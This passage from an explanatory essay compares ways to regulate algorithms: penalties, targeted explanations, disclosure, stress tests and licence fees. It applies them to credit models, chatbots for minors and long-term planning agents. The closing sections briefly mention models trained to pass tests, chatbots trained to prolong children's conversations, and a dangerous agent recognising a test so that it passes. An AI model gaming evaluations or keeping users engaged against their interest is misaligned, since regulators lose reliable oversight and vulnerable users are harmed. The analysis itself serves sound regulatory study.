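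The right penalty may also be more than a firm can pay. Suppose the economy does well 40% of the time even after a pessimistic forecast. The regulator still prefers the conservative policy. But with the mild penalty, the risky policy now earns the lender 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 on average, and the conservative one earns 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. To make the lender choose the conservative policy, the penalty has to push its profit from the risky one below about −0.3 when the economy does badly. If limited liability means that the owners cannot lose more than the firm's profit, no penalty will work.

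Gillis and colleagues point out that without such limits, a regulator could align the lender's choices completely by charging it the difference between its profit and the regulator's payoff. For the risky policy in a bad economy, the charge would be 2 − (−1) = 3. But the regulator would need to put a price on the public's gain or loss from every possible outcome, which is difficult for loans and much harder for a chatbot.

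### Explanations aimed at the conflict

In the game, an inspector can see which policy the lender chose. A real credit model may have hundreds of inputs, and the inspector may get only a short description of it. If that description covered only the model's accuracy, for example, the inspector might not be able to tell a risky policy from a conservative one.

One response is to allow only models simple enough for the regulator to understand completely. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compare this with letting the lender use any model but regulating a simple explanation of it. The explanation is a linear regression that summarises how the model's scores depend on a few inputs. The regulator decides how much each of those inputs may count on average, and the lender controls everything else.

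Let *f*<sub>L</sub> be the scores the lender would like to give and *f*<sub>R</sub> the scores the regulator would like. Let *x*<sub>E</sub> be the inputs in the explanation and *x*<sub>S</sub> the inputs that a simple model may use. When the two sides want different scores for the same people, the regulator does better with complex models and an explanation if

min<sub>*β*</sub> E[(*f*<sub>L</sub> − *f*<sub>R</sub> − *β*·*x*<sub>E</sub>)²] < min<sub>*β*</sub> E[(*f*<sub>R</sub> − *β*·*x*<sub>S</sub>)²].

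The left side is the part of the disagreement that the explanation cannot capture. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model cannot reproduce.

Suppose the regulator and the lender disagree only about home-equity credit lines, which let people borrow against their houses. Having one might be a good sign in a boom and a bad sign in a downturn, and the regulator worries more about downturns. The regulator needs to control only the weight on that input and can leave the rest of the model to the lender. Requiring simple models makes sense when the disagreement is large and spread across many inputs, or when a simple model predicts almost as well as a complex one.

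It also matters which inputs the explanation reports. Most explanation software picks the inputs that best summarise the model's scores overall. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does at least as well, and usually better, with the inputs that best capture its disagreement with the company. If a hiring model relies heavily on whether applicants have a degree, a general explanation will report the effect of degrees. But if the model screens out women because it penalises employment gaps, the explanation needs to report the effect of those gaps.

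#### A test on credit cards

The researchers tested this on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model used 518 inputs to predict repayment over two years and approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. The regulator wanted similar scores for minority and non-minority applicants. The explanations used five inputs. The results come from files they had kept out of training.

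| Model | Approval gap, in percentage points | Average squared error of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no rule | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, with a general explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted explanation | Almost 0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

According to the article's introduction, simple models reduced the gap by only 1.0 point, but in these results the gap fell to 1.8 or 1.0 points. Simple models therefore removed most of the gap, and their main drawback was lower accuracy.

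For example, the constraint reduced the weight on the share of a person's past credit accounts on which they had ever fallen behind. In the general explanation, the lender preferred a weight of 0.256, but the regulator required 0.143. For a borrower whose share was 10 percentage points higher, the lower weight reduced the predicted chance of default by 1.1 percentage points.

The regulator in this test was unusually capable. It knew the data as well as the lender did, and it found the right weights by training its own ideal model. To do this, a real agency would need much of the data and expertise of a credit bureau. The targeted explanation also closed the gap only at the 85% cut-off. The average gap in predicted repayment fell from 10.1 points to 4.0, and the remaining gap would still matter if the lender used the scores to set interest rates.

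### What full disclosure can achieve

A regulator that can see everything may not need to restrict training. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) models a market in which some firms want to discriminate and the regulator does not know which.

Suppose a loan officer rejects applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The officer may believe that people there default more often, or may be using addresses to avoid lending to a racial group. Banning the use of addresses would deprive honest lenders of a useful input, but allowing it would give dishonest lenders a way to discriminate. Rambachan and colleagues show that, when people make the decisions, even the best rule on inputs leaves some discrimination undetected.

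An algorithm changes this if the firm has to disclose its training data, its training procedure and the rule that turns predictions into decisions. The regulator can then check whether addresses predict default, and can require lenders to approve the same people if they have the same predictions and the same number of loans to give. In the model, the best policy allows every input that helps prediction, and discrimination disappears.

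Allowing more inputs can even help the group that the law is meant to protect. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. An algorithm that is given each student's race can learn that these students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and correct for the weaker letters. But US law often restricts the use of race, and the algorithm would need records of enough such students to learn the pattern.

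The result assumes that the regulator and the firms agree on what the model should predict. Rambachan and colleagues cite the care-management software as a case where people disagree about this, and disclosing its target would not have settled the disagreement. The result also assumes that the regulator wants exactly what a non-discriminating firm wants, and that people with identical records have the same average outcome regardless of group. Disclosure is therefore a strong remedy for prejudice, but a weaker remedy when every firm in the market profits from the same bad target.

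### Stress tests

A regulator that cannot interpret a model can still run it on cases it chooses. Gillis and colleagues describe a "discrimination stress test" that Gillis and Spiess proposed in 2019. It is modelled on bank stress tests, in which supervisors calculate how a bank would fare in a crisis. The regulator withholds the test cases from the developer until training is over.

An explanation describes how a lender's model uses a few inputs, while a stress test shows what the model does with a small set of applications. For example, the regulator could take 500 real applications, reduce every income by a fifth, add some missed payments, and see how many the model still approves. A stress test is usually easier to run than an explanation is to write, and it suits conflicts that people can describe better with examples than with a list of inputs.

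A stress test can also include as many members of a small group as the regulator likes. It will show whether the model treats them differently from similar applicants, but not whether the applicants the model rejects would have repaid.

### Rules that make failing firms stay away

A regulator could try to get firms with bad models to choose not to enter the market, instead of looking for those models itself. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies schemes in which a firm pays a fee for a licence whose value depends on test results.

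In the simplest version, a firm pays $1 million to take the test and gets a licence worth $20 million if it passes. A firm that knows its model breaks the rules will not take the test if its chance of passing by luck is below 1/20, or 5%. If the licence is worth $200 million, that chance has to be below 0.5%. A more valuable market therefore requires a stricter test or a higher fee.

Singh and colleagues prove that some requirements cannot work this way, no matter how good the test is. Suppose a model has to be at least 75% accurate for each of two groups. A firm has one model that is 95% accurate for the first group and 65% for the second, and another with those figures reversed. Both models fail, but if the firm flips a coin for each applicant to decide which model to use, its decisions are 80% accurate for both groups and meet the requirement.

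No licence can keep out both models and admit a coin flip between them. The coin flip's expected earnings are the average of the two models' earnings, so if each model would lose money, the coin flip would too. A scheme can therefore admit every compliant firm and deter every non-compliant one only if any random mixture of failing models also fails. There is also a technical condition about models exactly on the borderline. Standards for the worst-off group usually violate the mixture condition, as do checklists that fail a firm for missing any one item.

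The regulator could keep out every such mixture by requiring the two groups' accuracy figures to average more than 87.5%, but then it would turn away an honest firm whose single model was 85% accurate for everyone. If it lowered the required average to 75%, both of the lopsided models would qualify. The theorem is an argument only against relying on fees and licences to enforce worst-group standards. An inspector could still measure each group's accuracy and order a firm to improve.

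In one experiment, the fee was 15 and the licence could be worth up to 250. An image classifier trained with GroupDRO earned the maximum, while an ordinary one, which relied too much on image backgrounds, could not recover its fee. The regulator had built the test around that fault, so the result does not show that a licence scheme would catch a fault nobody had anticipated. The theory also assumes that firms know how good their models are and act only on expected profit.

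### Small groups in these models

All of this research describes the public interest with averages or with a few large groups. In the lender game, the regimes rank the same whether the regulator's payoff of 5 means that everyone gains 5 or that 98% of people gain about 6.1 and the other 2% lose 50 each.

Inspecting only after a bad outcome is the cheapest option in the game, but it depends on somebody noticing the outcome. Failures in a small group barely change the overall failure rate, so they may never trigger an inspection. The regulator would need a separate trigger for each group, and for very small groups it would have to inspect without waiting for a trigger.

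The credit card test combined all racial and ethnic minorities into one category, about 20% of the sample, and estimated membership from names and addresses. Suppose a tenth of that category belongs to a group with a 25% approval rate, and the rest have a 75% rate. The category's overall rate is then 70%, so the measured gap is zero if the majority's rate is also 70%.

Blattner and colleagues also prove that if a hospital and its software supplier differ only in which patients they care about most, there is no conflict between them as long as the supplier can use any model. A sufficiently flexible model predicts as well as possible for each kind of patient, regardless of how much weight each kind is given. But the proof does not account for limited data, which is the main problem for a group that supplies 2% of the cases. With so few cases, the weights can matter a good deal.

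A penalty on the gap between groups also affects small groups more than large ones. In Blattner and colleagues' formula, if the inputs reveal who belongs to a group, the regulator's ideal score for its members rises by *λ*/(2*m*), where *λ* is the weight on the gap and *m* is the group's share of applicants. The same *λ* therefore raises scores ten times as much for a group that makes up 2% of applicants as for one that makes up 20%, because the loss of accuracy falls on fewer people.

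Gillis and colleagues note that their model also leaves out privacy, how often to audit, and whether a firm collects good data. For example, a lender with little information about recent immigrants could pass an inspection of how it uses its data, even though better data would let it approve many more of these applicants.

### Which conditions favour which regime

| Condition | A rule before training | Inspection before release | Penalties or audits after release |
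|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between the firm and the public | Severe, or too complicated for a short explanation | Limited to a few inputs or situations | Small, or easy to turn into a penalty |
| Cost of inspection | High | Low | High, while outcomes are cheap to measure |
| Noise in outcomes | High, if inspection is also unreliable | High | Low |
| Limits on penalties | The firm cannot pay for the harm it might do | The firm cannot pay for the harm it might do | The firm can pay |
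| Reversibility of harm | Irreversible, and tests may miss it | Irreversible, but tests can find it | Mostly reversible |

A regulator can combine these regimes. For example, it could use a targeted explanation to control five inputs and ban some other inputs that the explanation cannot cover. Blattner and colleagues suggest combining explanations before release with fines for bad results afterwards.

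#### A credit model

The conflict between a lender and the public is fairly narrow, the lender's model stays fixed long enough for someone to examine it, and the lender's default rates depend heavily on the economy. These conditions favour inspecting the model before release, using an explanation aimed at the approval gap and a stress test that includes plenty of applicants from small groups.

The regulator could check a lender again when results for any one group looked bad. Many people the lender wrongly refuses can apply elsewhere, so the harm is often reversible and a modest delay is tolerable. A delay is less tolerable if most lenders buy the same model.

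#### A chatbot for minors

The company may earn more if a child keeps talking to its AI system, which could be bad for the child. Outcomes are very noisy, because a teenager's distress can have many causes and the conversations are private. Some harms, such as suicide, are irreversible. Waiting for bad results is therefore a poor main strategy, even if the company can afford large fines.

A regression on five inputs would explain very little about a chatbot, but a stress test would work well. Testers could pose as children in situations where the conflict is sharpest. For instance, they could say they have to go to bed and see whether the chatbot tries to keep them talking. They should also pose as children who are rare among users but at grave risk, such as those with an eating disorder.

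Testers would have to repeat this with new conversations for every major update, or the company could train the model to pass. Fixed limits on the product, such as the time limits in California's SB 1119, provide some protection even when the tests miss something. Disclosing the reward would help an inspector tell whether the developer had trained the model to prolong conversations. But it would not settle what a good conversation is, so the result that disclosure is sufficient for prejudiced lenders does not apply.

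#### A long-term planning agent

For the agents that Cohen and colleagues want to prohibit, the size of the possible loss changes the ranking of the regimes. Suppose the risky policy in the lender game gives the regulator −100 in a bad economy instead of −1. Even after an optimistic forecast, that policy is then worth ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × (−100) = −30 on average. An inspector would insist on the conservative policy whatever the forecast, so a ban achieves the same result and saves the cost of inspecting. The same holds for any loss greater than 4.

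The mild penalty worked perfectly when the loss was 1, but it fails with the larger loss. It still cuts the firm's profit only to 0, so the firm still takes the risk after every optimistic forecast, and the regulator's average payoff falls from 2.75 to −22. A harsher penalty would deter a firm that could pay it, but no developer could pay for a catastrophe. Licence fees have a similar weakness. If a developer expects to earn $200 billion from a successful agent, a $1 billion fee will deter it only if a dangerous agent has less than a 0.5% chance of passing the test, and an agent that recognises the test might have a higher chance.

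The case for a ban thus depends mostly on how bad the worst outcome could be and how likely it is. If the loss is really 1, banning the risky policy leaves the public 0.75 worse off than a well-chosen penalty would. If it is 100, relying on that penalty leaves the public 24 worse off than a ban would. A regulator can estimate a lender's losses from past recessions, but it has no such record for an agent that nobody has built.
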